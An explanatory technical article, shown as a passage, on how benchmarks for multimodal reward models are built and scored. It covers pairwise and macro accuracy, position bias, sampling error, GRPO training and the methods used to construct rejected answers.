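# Reward-model benchmarks for multimodal reasoning: how they are built and whether their scores predict results in reinforcement learning

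## What a multimodal reward model does and how benchmarks score it

A multimodal reward model grades the answers of a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. Developers use the grades to pick the best of several answers or to train the model that wrote them, which researchers call the policy in both cases. A reward model's grading mistakes carry over to the policy, so research groups have built benchmarks to test the reward models themselves.

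Suppose a bar chart shows a shop's sales by quarter, and the question asks how much sales rose between the first quarter and the third. One answer uses the correct values for the two bars, 40 and 65, and gives 25. Another uses 55 for the third quarter and gives 15. Both answers are fluent and subtract correctly, so only the image shows which is right. The reward model receives the image, the question and the answers, and it should rank the first answer higher.

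A benchmark stores this case as a preference pair: a question with a chosen (better) and a rejected (worse) answer. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 such pairs, and *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211. The right choice often depends on a small detail. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an item in which the question asks for the main objects in a photograph of a dog tied to a bench, and the rejected answer invents an inscription on the bench. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite picked the right answer when the pair was in English, but in French it picked the wrong one and cited the invented inscription as a strength.

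### Scalar models, judges and process models

A scalar reward model takes an image, a question and one answer, and outputs one number. Developers generally build one by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a linear layer (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). That layer can be very small. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) leave the underlying model (Alibaba's Qwen3-VL) unchanged, average its internal activations over the words of the answer, and multiply the average by one learned vector, which has 2,048 entries in the two-billion-parameter version. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the network and generates no text.

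A judge is a generative reward model that reads the answers and writes a verdict. Laskar and colleagues show it the image, the question and two answers labelled A and B. They ask it to pick the winner based on correctness, completeness, relevance and the absence of unsupported claims, and to give a brief reason. When they didn't ask for a reason, accuracy fell by 2.2% for Qwen3-VL-2B and by 4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Judges can also grade one answer at a time. Writing the verdict makes a judge slower than a scalar model, but a judge can be more accurate. On the MMRB2 benchmark, Li, Fan and colleagues found that their Qwen3-VL backbone scored 64.6% as a judge and 59.9% with their scalar head. They trained the head without any human preference labels, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

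A process reward model takes the question, the steps so far and the current step, and outputs a score for the current step. On the chart question, it should pass the reading of the first bar and mark down the misreading of the third. The subtraction that follows is harder to score, because 55 minus 40 is 15 but the solution has already gone wrong. Developers handle this differently. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels for local correctness, under which the subtraction passes, from labels for the estimated chance that a solution continuing from this step will reach the right answer, under which it fails. VisualPRM, a process reward model for image questions, uses the second kind. "Process" refers only to what the model grades, and some process reward models output only a number while others write a critique first.

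### How a scalar model learns from pairs

Nobody tells a scalar model that an answer deserves 2.0. It learns from preference pairs, through a formula for paired comparisons known as the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to question $x$ (image included), $y^+$ for the chosen answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The probability that the chosen answer wins is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

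and the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

If the model scores the answer "25" at 2.0 and the answer "15" at 1.0, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, and training then moves the scores towards the right order.

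Only the difference enters the loss. Add some number $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to question $x$, and it cancels:

$$\big(r(x,y^+) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y^-) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

Scores of 102 and 101 fit the data exactly as well as 2.0 and 1.0, and $c(x)$ can differ for every question. A score of 2.0 on one chart and 1.5 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better. When statisticians rank a single set of competitors, the scores also include an arbitrary constant, but one constraint fixes it. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes all the scores sum to zero. A reward model would need one constraint per question. Li, Fan and colleagues reduce the problem with a loss that also compares each chosen answer with the rejected answers to other items in the same training batch, which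 links the score scales of different items.

### Pairwise accuracy and the order of the answers

Benchmarks avoid the problem by comparing answers only within a question. Over $N$ preference pairs, pairwise accuracy is

$$\text{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. For a judge, the verdict replaces the inequality. Many benchmarks also report macro accuracy, the plain mean over task categories.

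Random guessing scores 50% on average. On 1,250 pairs, sampling noise alone would move a guesser's score between about 47% and 53%, so scores close to 50% may reflect chance. Scores well below 50% have other causes. Qwen2-VL-7B scored only 28.3% on VL-RewardBench because Li, Wei and colleagues built most of the benchmark from pairs that this model and three other small ones got wrong. Formatting can also push a judge's score below 50%, because Laskar and colleagues count a verdict that their script cannot parse as an error. At the upper end, GPT-4o scored 65.8% in the original tests, and GPT-5 later scored 81.7% on the English pairs in the tests by Laskar and colleagues.

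The verdict of a judge that sees two answers side by side can depend on which comes first, a problem that scalar models avoid by scoring each answer alone. Laskar and colleagues measured this position bias as the gap in accuracy between the original order and the reversed one. On the VL-RewardBench pairs, averaged over 25 languages, the gap was 2.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 36 points for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B and 56 points for InternVL-3.5-2B. For text judges, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports contradictory verdicts after a swap on 25% to 76% of pairs, depending on the judge. The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), when Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the same position in both orders, it was almost always the second, while judges of edited video in *MEDit-Bench* (2026) tended to favour the first.

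A judge that always picks the first answer would score 100% on a benchmark that always lists the better answer first, and 0% on one that always lists it second. Randomizing the order brings its score to 50%, the same as guessing. Li, Wei and colleagues therefore ask each judge about every pair five times, shuffle the order each time and take the majority verdict. Repeating the question without shuffling would do little to correct for order bias. In *MEDit-Bench*, three runs in the same order agreed 83% to 87% of the time, but swapping the two videos changed the human-made video's win rate from 55.6% to 20.2%.

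Extra votes do not help every judge. GPT-4o's macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, but between one vote and five, Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points and Molmo-72B lost 2.6. Binomial arithmetic suggests why. If votes are independent, taking the majority of five raises a judge's chance of being right about a pair from 60% to 68%, but lowers a 40% chance to 32%. Voting therefore reinforces the answer a judge already favors, which is the wrong one for many pairs in a benchmark full of pairs that mislead judges.

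### The two uses a benchmark is meant to forecast

In best-of-N, the simpler use, the policy writes N answers, the reward model ranks them, and the user gets the top one. The table below shows four answers that a policy might write to the chart question, with invented scores from a scalar reward model. The last two columns are for reinforcement learning.

| Sampled answer | Score | Advantage from the score | Advantage from an answer checker |
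|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 40 and 65, explains, answers 25 | 2.0 | +1.34 | +1 |
| Reads 40 and 55, explains, answers 15 | 1.0 | +0.45 | −1 |
| Answers 25 without explanation | 0.0 | −0.45 | +1 |
| Adds the bars, answers 105 | −1.0 | −1.34 | −1 |

Best-of-4 returns the answer with a score of 2.0, which is correct. A judge used in place of a scalar model selects an answer by comparing them in pairs. Li, Wei and colleagues did this with eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of image questions from many academic disciplines. Using GPT-4o as the judge raised the accuracy of the policy LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 35.7% to 52.5% without changing the policy.

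Reinforcement learning does change the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the usual objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

averaged over the training questions. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the policy before training. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\lambda$ sets the price of drifting.

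A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. An update begins with a group of answers to one question, such as the four above. The reward model scores them, and GRPO turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}.$$

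The mean of the four scores is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 1.12, so the answer with 2.0 gets an advantage of 1.5/1.12, or +1.34. The update makes the words in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the words in answers with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much the policy gains from moving any one word's probability in a single update. The arbitrary shift $c(x)$ cancels out here as well, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO works with a reward model or with a checkable reward; with a process reward model, the advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that follow.

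In these invented scores, the reward model makes one error by ranking the well-explained misreading above the terse correct answer. The error doesn't affect best-of-4, because another correct answer still scores highest. It does affect GRPO, which makes the misreading more likely and the terse correct answer less likely. The reward model ranks three of the four right-wrong pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 75% in both cases, even though the selection is correct and the update is partly harmful.

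Two other algorithms appear often in this literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from which GRPO derives, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group mean. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that fixed pairs cannot adapt as the policy changes.

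### When a program can check the answer

The chart question has one right answer, so a short program can compare it with the policy's answer and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The group's rewards then have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The table's last column shows the resulting advantages, which are positive for the two correct answers and negative for the two wrong ones. For training on questions like this, a learned reward model adds computation and error to a check that string matching does well. But when all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the program gives them equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a training set-up that keeps only samples with a nonzero advantage.

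A checker, however, needs a stored answer. Training sets include answers, but a user's question about a new chart comes without one, so Best-of-N needs another way to choose among responses to new questions. Open-ended requests have no single right answer, and judges do worst on them. In tests by Laskar and colleagues, GPT-5 was right on 87.7% of the mathematical pairs and 60.9% of those for general instructions.

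Faulty reasoning can also produce a correct answer. A policy that misreads the bars as 50 and 75 still answers 25, and the checker gives it full reward. VL-RewardBench includes pairs in which both final answers are correct. Its human reviewers preferred the response with more complete and logical steps, whereas a checker would score the two equally.

The problem is larger for images than for text, because a policy can sometimes earn the reward without using the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on checkable answers with the images withheld. Tested with images, the models showed roughly half of the improvement that training with images brings at three billion parameters, and nearly four fifths at seven billion. This does not show that a learned reward model would do better. Ye and colleagues keep the checkable reward and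 propose changing the questions so that nobody can answer them without the image. Liu and colleagues find that in reinforcement learning on text, outcome rewards can beat process reward models, whose noisier scores a policy may learn to exploit.

When a learned reward model is necessary, its builders usually judge it by pairwise accuracy before using it in training. But a benchmark's pairs are fixed, and in the reasoning part of VL-RewardBench they come from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During training, the reward model scores the policy's own answers, which change with every update. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the two sets of answers differ substantially, and Pan and colleagues add that the reward model must extrapolate further as training proceeds. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are (the reward variance), which accuracy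 does not measure. It remains to be shown that reward models with higher benchmark scores produce better policies.

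## Which tasks a benchmark contains and how the total is computed

A benchmark total is an average, so it depends on which pairs the builders collected and how much weight each group of pairs gets. Four benchmarks come up repeatedly in work on vision-language reward models. Two of them, VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, appeared above. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) took a small test set from the human preference rankings it collected for training. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) added answers that contain generated images.

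| Benchmark | Pairs | Task mix | Source of the questions | Who decided which answer is better | Share of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 | 749 hallucination, 318 reasoning, 183 general | Five preference datasets; MMMU-Pro and MathVerse for reasoning | Existing human or AI labels, or GPT-4o drafts for reasoning; graduate students checked them all | 25% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 | 1,200 short visual questions, 1,096 reasoning, 1,008 safety, 654 preference, 630 knowledge, 623 correctness | Eleven existing datasets | Hired experts for 2,421 pairs, existing answer keys for the rest | 21% |
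| MM-RLHF reward benchmark | 170 | Multiple choice, long answers, short answers, safety, video | The MM-RLHF training set | Human annotators, who ranked all answers to a question | No separate category |
| MMRB2 | 4,000 | 1,000 each for text-to-image, image editing, mixed text-and-image generation, and reasoning | 21 existing and new tasks | Paid annotators, three per item | 25% |

"Reasoning" covers different work in each benchmark. VL-RewardBench uses college-level questions from MMMU-Pro and visual mathematics from MathVerse. In Multimodal RewardBench, 514 of the reasoning pairs are mathematics problems and 582 are code, either Python for charts or LaTeX that reproduces a screenshot of an equation, table or algorithm. The LaTeX task is closer to transcription than to reasoning. MMRB2 takes 722 of its 1,000 reasoning pairs from BLINK and MindCube, two collections of perception and spatial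 puzzles. GPT-4o scored 70.5% on the reasoning pairs of VL-RewardBench, 64.7% on those of Multimodal RewardBench and 51.9% on those of MMRB2. Differences in prompts and in how hard the builders made the pairs contribute to that spread, but a "reasoning score" is still hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark it came from.

The labels also come from different sources. For the reasoning pairs in VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o drafted a label with its reasons, and human reviewers then accepted or corrected it. The draft could have swayed the reviewers mainly when both answers were correct, because the answer key settles the label when one is wrong. GPT-4o got the highest reasoning score of the sixteen judges that Li, Wei and colleagues tested, 6.3 points above the next. It may have been the best judge, but its role in drafting the labels may also have raised its score. On a sample of 100 pairs,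 the reviewers' agreement averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Yasunaga and colleagues paid subject experts $250 an hour, and three experts judged each item. At first, all three agreed in 61% of cases on whether an answer was correct. This rose to 75% after they received new instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. A majority vote settled disagreements.

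The public release of Multimodal RewardBench omits 500 pairs about hateful memes that the paper's version included, because of a restrictive licence. Judges did badly on those pairs. Without them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total would rise from 72.0% to 73.2%, so scores on the public release are not quite comparable with those in the paper.

### Thinking with images

Some answers in MMRB2's reasoning task come from ordinary vision-language models that write text. Others come from "sketchpad" agents, which can call Python and image-editing tools to produce pictures while they work. Given the bar chart from the previous section, such an agent might draw a line from the top of a bar to the axis before reading off the value. The reward model has to choose between two complete solutions, including any intermediate images.

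Three annotators checked the reasoning in each solution that reached the correct answer. A solution could become the chosen answer only if none of them found a major error. In 324 of the 1,000 pairs, the rejected answer is correct but all three annotators faulted its reasoning. In the rest, the rejected answer is wrong. Hu and colleagues show every pair to the judge in both orders and count both verdicts.

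| Judge | Reasoning | Average of the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 57.3% |

Hu and colleagues report human accuracy above 90%. Their detailed figure, 95.6%, is how often annotators agreed with one another on the three generation tasks. Before calculating it, they dropped the pairs on which annotators diverged widely or had no clear preference, which left only about half of the pairs. For reasoning, they discarded solutions on which the annotators disagreed, so high agreement is a result of the selection. People judging unfiltered answers would probably agree less often, which would narrow the gap between models and humans. The best judge in the table dates from November 2025, and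 newer models may score higher.

Even within the reasoning task, the mix of pairs affects the score. In 297 pairs, one solution contains images and the other is text only, and every judge tended to favour the one with images. GPT-5 was right on 88.2% of these pairs when annotators preferred the solution with images and on 38.9% when they preferred the text-only one. The two cases are almost equally common in MMRB2. GPT-5's reasoning score would be about 78% if annotators had preferred the solution with images in all 297 pairs, and about 63% if they had always preferred the text-only one.

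### Overall and macro accuracy

Suppose a benchmark has $C$ categories, with $n_c$ pairs in category $c$ and $N$ pairs altogether, and a reward model has accuracy $a_c$ in each category. The two usual totals are

$$\text{overall} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{n_c}{N}\,a_c, \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} a_c.$$

In VL-RewardBench, hallucination pairs account for 60% of the weight in overall accuracy and a third in macro accuracy. The choice between these two measures makes a large difference for two scalar reward models, Skywork-VL-Reward (*Skywork-VL Reward*, 2025) and IXC-2.5-Reward (*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, 2025).

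| | Pairs | Skywork-VL-Reward | IXC-2.5-Reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 183 | 65.75% | 80.11% | −14.36 |
| Hallucination | 749 | 79.84% | 65.29% | +14.55 |
| Reasoning | 318 | 60.88% | 60.25% | +0.63 |
| Overall | 1,250 | 72.95% | 66.18% | +6.8 |
| Macro | | 68.82% | 68.55% | +0.3 |

Skywork-VL-Reward leads by 6.8 points overall because it does better on hallucination, the largest category. If each category counts equally, its lower score on general questions nearly cancels that advantage. The two models differ on reasoning by only about two pairs out of 318.

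A macro lead of 0.3 points can also disappear from one test to another. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* reports 65.8% overall and 70.0% macro for its own model, IXC-2.5-Reward, while the category scores above give 66.2% and 68.6%. A macro score of 70.0% would put the model in the lead.

Neither overall accuracy nor macro accuracy is a good guide to a model's reasoning score. In the original tests of VL-RewardBench, Phi-3.5-Vision and Llama-3.2-11B both scored 56.6% on reasoning, yet they were 14.7 percentage points apart in overall accuracy and 7.1 apart in macro accuracy. The two totals also rank some models differently. Molmo-72B scored higher than GPT-4o-mini in overall accuracy (44.1% to 41.5%) but lower in macro accuracy (43.7% to 44.8%).

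Li, Wei and colleagues recommend macro accuracy because their categories differ so much in size. However, one pair in the smallest category, general, then moves the score as much as four hallucination pairs do. The score therefore depends more on which 183 general pairs happened to be included in the benchmark.

Multimodal RewardBench weights each category by its number of pairs when it computes the total. With this mix of tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied at 72.0%, although their scores differed by category. Claude scored 9.6 points higher on code and 7.6 points higher on knowledge, while Gemini scored 17.7 points higher on bias. The bias questions show a person and ask, for example, whether that person is rich or poor; the correct answer is that the picture does not provide enough information. A developer who wants a reward model for mathematics and code would have reason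 to prefer Claude, which was right on 66.7% of the reasoning pairs, compared with 61.8% for Gemini.

### How large a gap has to be

The 318 reasoning pairs in VL-RewardBench are a sample of the many that its builders could have collected. For an accuracy $\hat p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p = 0.65$ and $n = 318$, the square root is 0.027 and the margin is 5.2 points. A reward model that scores 65% could plausibly have a true accuracy from 60% to 70% on pairs of this kind. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 2,200 reasoning pairs. The same calculation gives 2.8 points for the reasoning pairs in Multimodal RewardBench and 3.0 for those in MMRB2. MMRB2 shows each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of verdicts but adds no new questions.

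If the errors in two models' scores were independent, the gap between the scores would have a larger margin of error than either score alone, about 7.4 points for two models near 65% on 318 pairs. In practice both models judge the same pairs, so only the pairs that exactly one of them gets right help show which is better. If those make up a fraction $d$ of the $n$ pairs, the margin for two models with similar accuracy is roughly $1.96\sqrt{d/n}$. With 318 pairs, that is 4.9 points for $d = 0.2$ and 6.0 for $d = 0.3$. Calculating $d$ requires both models' verdicts on every pair, which a table of percentages does not contain.

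Thirteen of the sixteen judges in the original VL-RewardBench tests scored between 54.9% and 62.3% on reasoning, a range of only 7.4 points, so most of their order within it could be due to chance. GPT-4o's 6.3-point lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro is a borderline case. The margin of error accounts only for the random sampling of pairs and leaves out error from mislabelled pairs or an unusual choice of source dataset.

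### Stricter scoring rules

Pairwise accuracy gives credit for each comparison separately, even when several comparisons concern the same question. Zhang and colleagues had annotators rank several answers to each question, which yields several pairs per question. Alongside ordinary accuracy they report ACC+, the share of questions for which the reward model orders every pair correctly. With $Q$ questions, and with $P_q$ as the set of pairs $(i,j)$ in which annotators ranked answer $i$ above answer $j$, this is

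$$\text{ACC+} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\ \prod_{(i,j)\in P_q}\mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_q,y_i) > r(x_q,y_j)\,\big].$$

If a reward model puts even one pair in the wrong order, the product for that question is 0. For the chart question in the previous section, annotators might rank the explained correct answer first, followed by the terse correct answer, the misreading and the sum of the bars. If the hypothetical reward model swaps the middle two, it gets five of the six pairs right, a pairwise accuracy of 83%, but the question adds nothing to its ACC+.

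Guessing also scores much lower. A scalar model that assigns random scores ranks four answers correctly once in 24 attempts on average. A judge that guesses at random on each of the six pairs gets all six right once in 64, because its verdicts can contradict one another.

On this benchmark, GPT-4o scored 74% in ordinary accuracy and 50% in ACC+. The 7-billion-parameter reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained scored 85% and 67%. The published ACC+ values are consistent with 46 questions, ten in each of four categories and six in safety, or about 3.7 pairs per question. If GPT-4o's errors were spread randomly across the pairs, its ACC+ would be about a third. The actual 50% suggests that its errors are concentrated in a smaller number of difficult questions.

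The 17-point gap in ACC+ amounts to eight of the 46 questions, and the 95% margin of error for the difference between two independent scores is about 20 points. The test questions also come from the same dataset as the reward model's training data, which probably helped it. The order reverses on VL-RewardBench, where the model's three category scores average 51.0%, compared with 62.4% for GPT-4o.

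*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores a reward model on whether it finds the best of four answers, which is closer to what Best-of-N requires. Its image benchmark has 240 questions from users of an online playground for vision-language models, divided equally among visual questions, safety and visual reasoning. Annotators ranked answers from eight models, and the standard test uses four of the eight, chosen at random. A random guess is right 25% of the time. The rule ignores the order of the other three answers, so the invented reward model in the chart example gets full credit. But a reward model that picks the second-best answer gets none, even if the top two are almost equally good.

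Changing the tasks and scoring rule can reverse a ranking. The reward model built by Yang and colleagues beat GPT-5 by 82.2% to 75.0% in macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench, but GPT-5 beat it by 87.1% to 62.5% on their own image benchmark. That gap of nearly 25 points is too large for sampling error to explain. But GPT-5 wrote one of the eight answers to each question, which could have raised its score if annotators often ranked that answer first and GPT-5 rates its own writing more highly. The visual reasoning part has only 80 questions, so an accuracy of 60% there has a margin of sampling error of about 11 points either way.

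For video, Yang and colleagues ranked answers from 19 models using about 94,000 pairwise human judgments. Such judgments can form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. An algorithm removed 22% of the combined preferences to break the circles, leaving 495 questions with a consistent order. No reward model picked the best of four answers more than 50.7% of the time. Some of the difficulty may come from the rankings themselves, because the annotators' preferences often conflicted.

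### Whether the mix matches the training questions

A developer who knows what a policy will train on can replace the benchmark's weights. If a fraction $q_c$ of the training questions belongs to category $c$, the relevant total is $\sum_c q_c a_c$. Whether Skywork-VL-Reward or IXC-2.5-Reward ranks higher then depends almost entirely on whether the training set has more hallucination questions or more general ones. The published category shares in VL-RewardBench don't help in choosing between the two models, because those shares are what remained after difficulty filtering and human review.

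Zhang and colleagues published the make-up of both the MM-RLHF benchmark and the project's training set, so the two can be compared directly. Multiple-choice questions make up 7% of the 30,000 training questions but about 22% of the benchmark, while short-answer questions make up 40% of the training set and also about 22% of the benchmark. Reweighting the category scores to match the training mix barely changes ordinary accuracy. GPT-4o stays at 74%, and the project's own reward model goes from 85% to 84%. A mismatch in the shares matters only when the reward models being compared are strong at different tasks, as Skywork-VL-Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward are.

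Reweighting categories cannot correct for a category whose questions are unlike those the reward model will have to judge. A high score on MMRB2's spatial puzzles is weak evidence of how well a model judges answers to geometry problems, and a score on the LaTeX pairs in Multimodal RewardBench is little evidence of how well it judges either kind of problem.

Reasoning pairs are easy to build because their source datasets have answer keys, but those keys often make a learned reward unnecessary in training. Pairs with two correct answers and pairs from open-ended requests are more informative about cases where training needs a learned reward, but benchmarks have fewer of them. VL-RewardBench has 183 general pairs, so a score of 50% on them has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

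## How the rejected answers are made

Two benchmarks with the same mix of tasks can test different skills, because a reward model can use any difference between the chosen and rejected answers to tell them apart. If the rejected answer differs only in misreading a bar in a chart, the reward model must check the chart. It can pick out the rejected answer without the chart if that answer is also longer or comes from a weaker model with a recognisable style.

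Benchmark builders obtain rejected answers in four main ways. The table shows an example of each, using the chart question from the first section, where sales rise from 40 to 65.

| Method | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
| Natural mistake | A model reads the third bar as 55 and answers 15 |
| Noise injected into a correct description | "Four bars show sales by quarter, and a dashed line marks the target." The chart has no such line |
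| Minimal edit | "Sales rose from 40 to 65" becomes "Sales rose from 40 to 55" |
| Planted reasoning error | The solution calls the first bar the tallest, but still computes 65 − 40 = 25 |

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides negatives more coarsely into natural, rule-based and minimal-edit ones. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains no images and covers agents that work in text and call software tools. Natural negatives are mistakes that agents made during a task. Rule-based ones follow a fixed recipe, such as dropping one of the user's conditions, changing a number in a budget or repeating a tool call that has already failed. For a minimal edit, a language model changes a small part of what the agent wrote in one of the best runs, but leaves the log of tool calls and results unchanged. Like the image in a vision-language benchmark, the log is fixed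 evidence against which the reward model can check the text.

About 70% of the runs in Plan-RewardBench are natural, 22% are minimal edits and 8% are rule-based. Wang and colleagues chose not to balance the three types, because adding more of the rare ones tended to produce rejected runs with telltale artifacts.

### Natural mistakes and who labels them

The reasoning pairs in VL-RewardBench use natural mistakes. Li, Wei and colleagues started from 1,568 questions in MMMU-Pro and 1,546 in MathVerse. From MathVerse they took only the subsets that rely most on the diagram. They then built the pairs in four steps:

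1. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the questions and showed their reasoning.
2. Two answers to the same question became a candidate pair only if their word counts $l_1$ and $l_2$ satisfied $|l_1-l_2|/\min(l_1,l_2) < 0.1$. A 100-word answer could go with one of 109 words but not with one of 110. This gave 1,204 candidate pairs.
3. GPT-4o drafted a label for each pair.
4. Three of the researchers checked the drafts and two more reviewed the result. They threw out pairs with two wrong answers and compared the reasoning only when both answers were correct.

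The checks removed 886 pairs, nearly three quarters, and left 318.

A small bias in these drafts could explain why GPT-4o later came first on reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat it on the other two categories, by 50.8% to 49.1% on general questions and by 72.5% to 67.6% on hallucination. GPT-4o led Gemini on reasoning by 20 pairs. Its drafts might have swayed the reviewers towards the wrong label on ten pairs, or 3% of the labels. If GPT-4o had agreed with all ten wrong labels and Gemini with none, correcting them would take ten pairs from GPT-4o and give ten to Gemini, which would erase the lead.

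There is also evidence that the reviewers did not simply approve the drafts. As a judge, GPT-4o disagreed with the final labels on 29.5% of the reasoning pairs, so the reviewers must have overruled it often, unless its verdicts vary greatly between prompts. Wang and colleagues guard against a related problem by using one set of models to generate the runs and another to label them. Benchmark builders could also leave the drafting model out of the ranking, or have people label a sample of pairs without seeing the drafts.

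Natural mistakes can also reveal which model made them. When a strong and a weak model both answer a question, the correct answer comes more often from the strong one, so a reward model can score above chance by preferring the strong model's style. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect with M-JudgeBench, a benchmark of 3,712 pairs. In some pairs the right and wrong solutions come from the same model, sampled at different settings, and in others they come from different models. On short solutions, all twenty judges did better when the solutions came from different models, with an average accuracy of 66% against 56%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 57.7% on same-model pairs and 80.8% on different-model pairs.

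Style may explain only part of the gap, because two models may also approach a question differently, which could make a mistake easier to see. On long solutions, the average gap was only about one point. Only two models wrote these solutions, and if they were about equally reliable, recognising which one wrote a solution would have helped little.

### Noise in a correct description

The rejected answers in POVID, a training dataset from which VL-RewardBench drew hallucination pairs, are correct image descriptions with false content added. The builders know which description they altered, so nobody has to judge which answer is better.

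The spoiled answers tend to resemble one another. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Devil Is in the Details* that POVID's rejected answers often contain descriptive details unrelated to the question. A reward model can learn to penalize irrelevant details without checking whether they are true. When the researchers slightly reworded the two answers in one example, their reward model no longer ranked the chosen answer higher.

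### Edits of a single fact

Editing an answer avoids most of these differences because the rest of the answer stays the same. In an example from Li, Fan and colleagues, "two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes "two brown horses beside a blue fence", so both captions have the same author, length and style. Having a model write the whole rejected caption is riskier. When Li, Fan and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer human captions to model-written ones, it scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance.

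*Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more automated procedure, which starts with a structured list of the objects in a scene and the relations between them. A program replaces one element of the caption, corrects the grammar, and uses a separate language model to check that the meaning has changed. It makes up to ten attempts to produce four valid negatives, and drops the caption if it fails.

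An edited caption can be grammatical but implausible. If an edit turns "a man riding a horse" into "a horse riding a man", a reward model can reject the result from general knowledge, without using the image. According to *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), SugarCrepe, a benchmark of edited captions, therefore discards negatives that a text-only model can reject.

### Errors planted in a correct solution

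M-JudgeBench also contains 738 pairs in which the rejected answer reaches the right result through faulty reasoning, which an answer checker would miss. Chen and colleagues chose fairly easy visual questions that several models answered correctly. They then prompted a language model to insert one type of error into a correct solution while changing as little as possible and keeping the final answer. The original solution serves as the chosen answer. Benchmarks with step labels, covered in a later section, also test whether a model can locate the error.

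There are three types of error. A visual misreading misstates something in the image. A logical error is an invalid or unsupported step. Incidental mistakes are misspellings, missing phrases or swapped digits, such as 10210 for 12010. For incidental mistakes, the model is instructed to preserve 95% of the text.

The table gives scores for seven of the twenty judges. For comparison, the last column shows their accuracy on natural mistakes when one model wrote both short solutions.

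| Judge | Visual misreading | Logical error | Incidental mistake | Natural mistake, same author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 73.6% |
| Seed1.6-VL | 97.6% | 98.7% | 98.0% | 60.4% |
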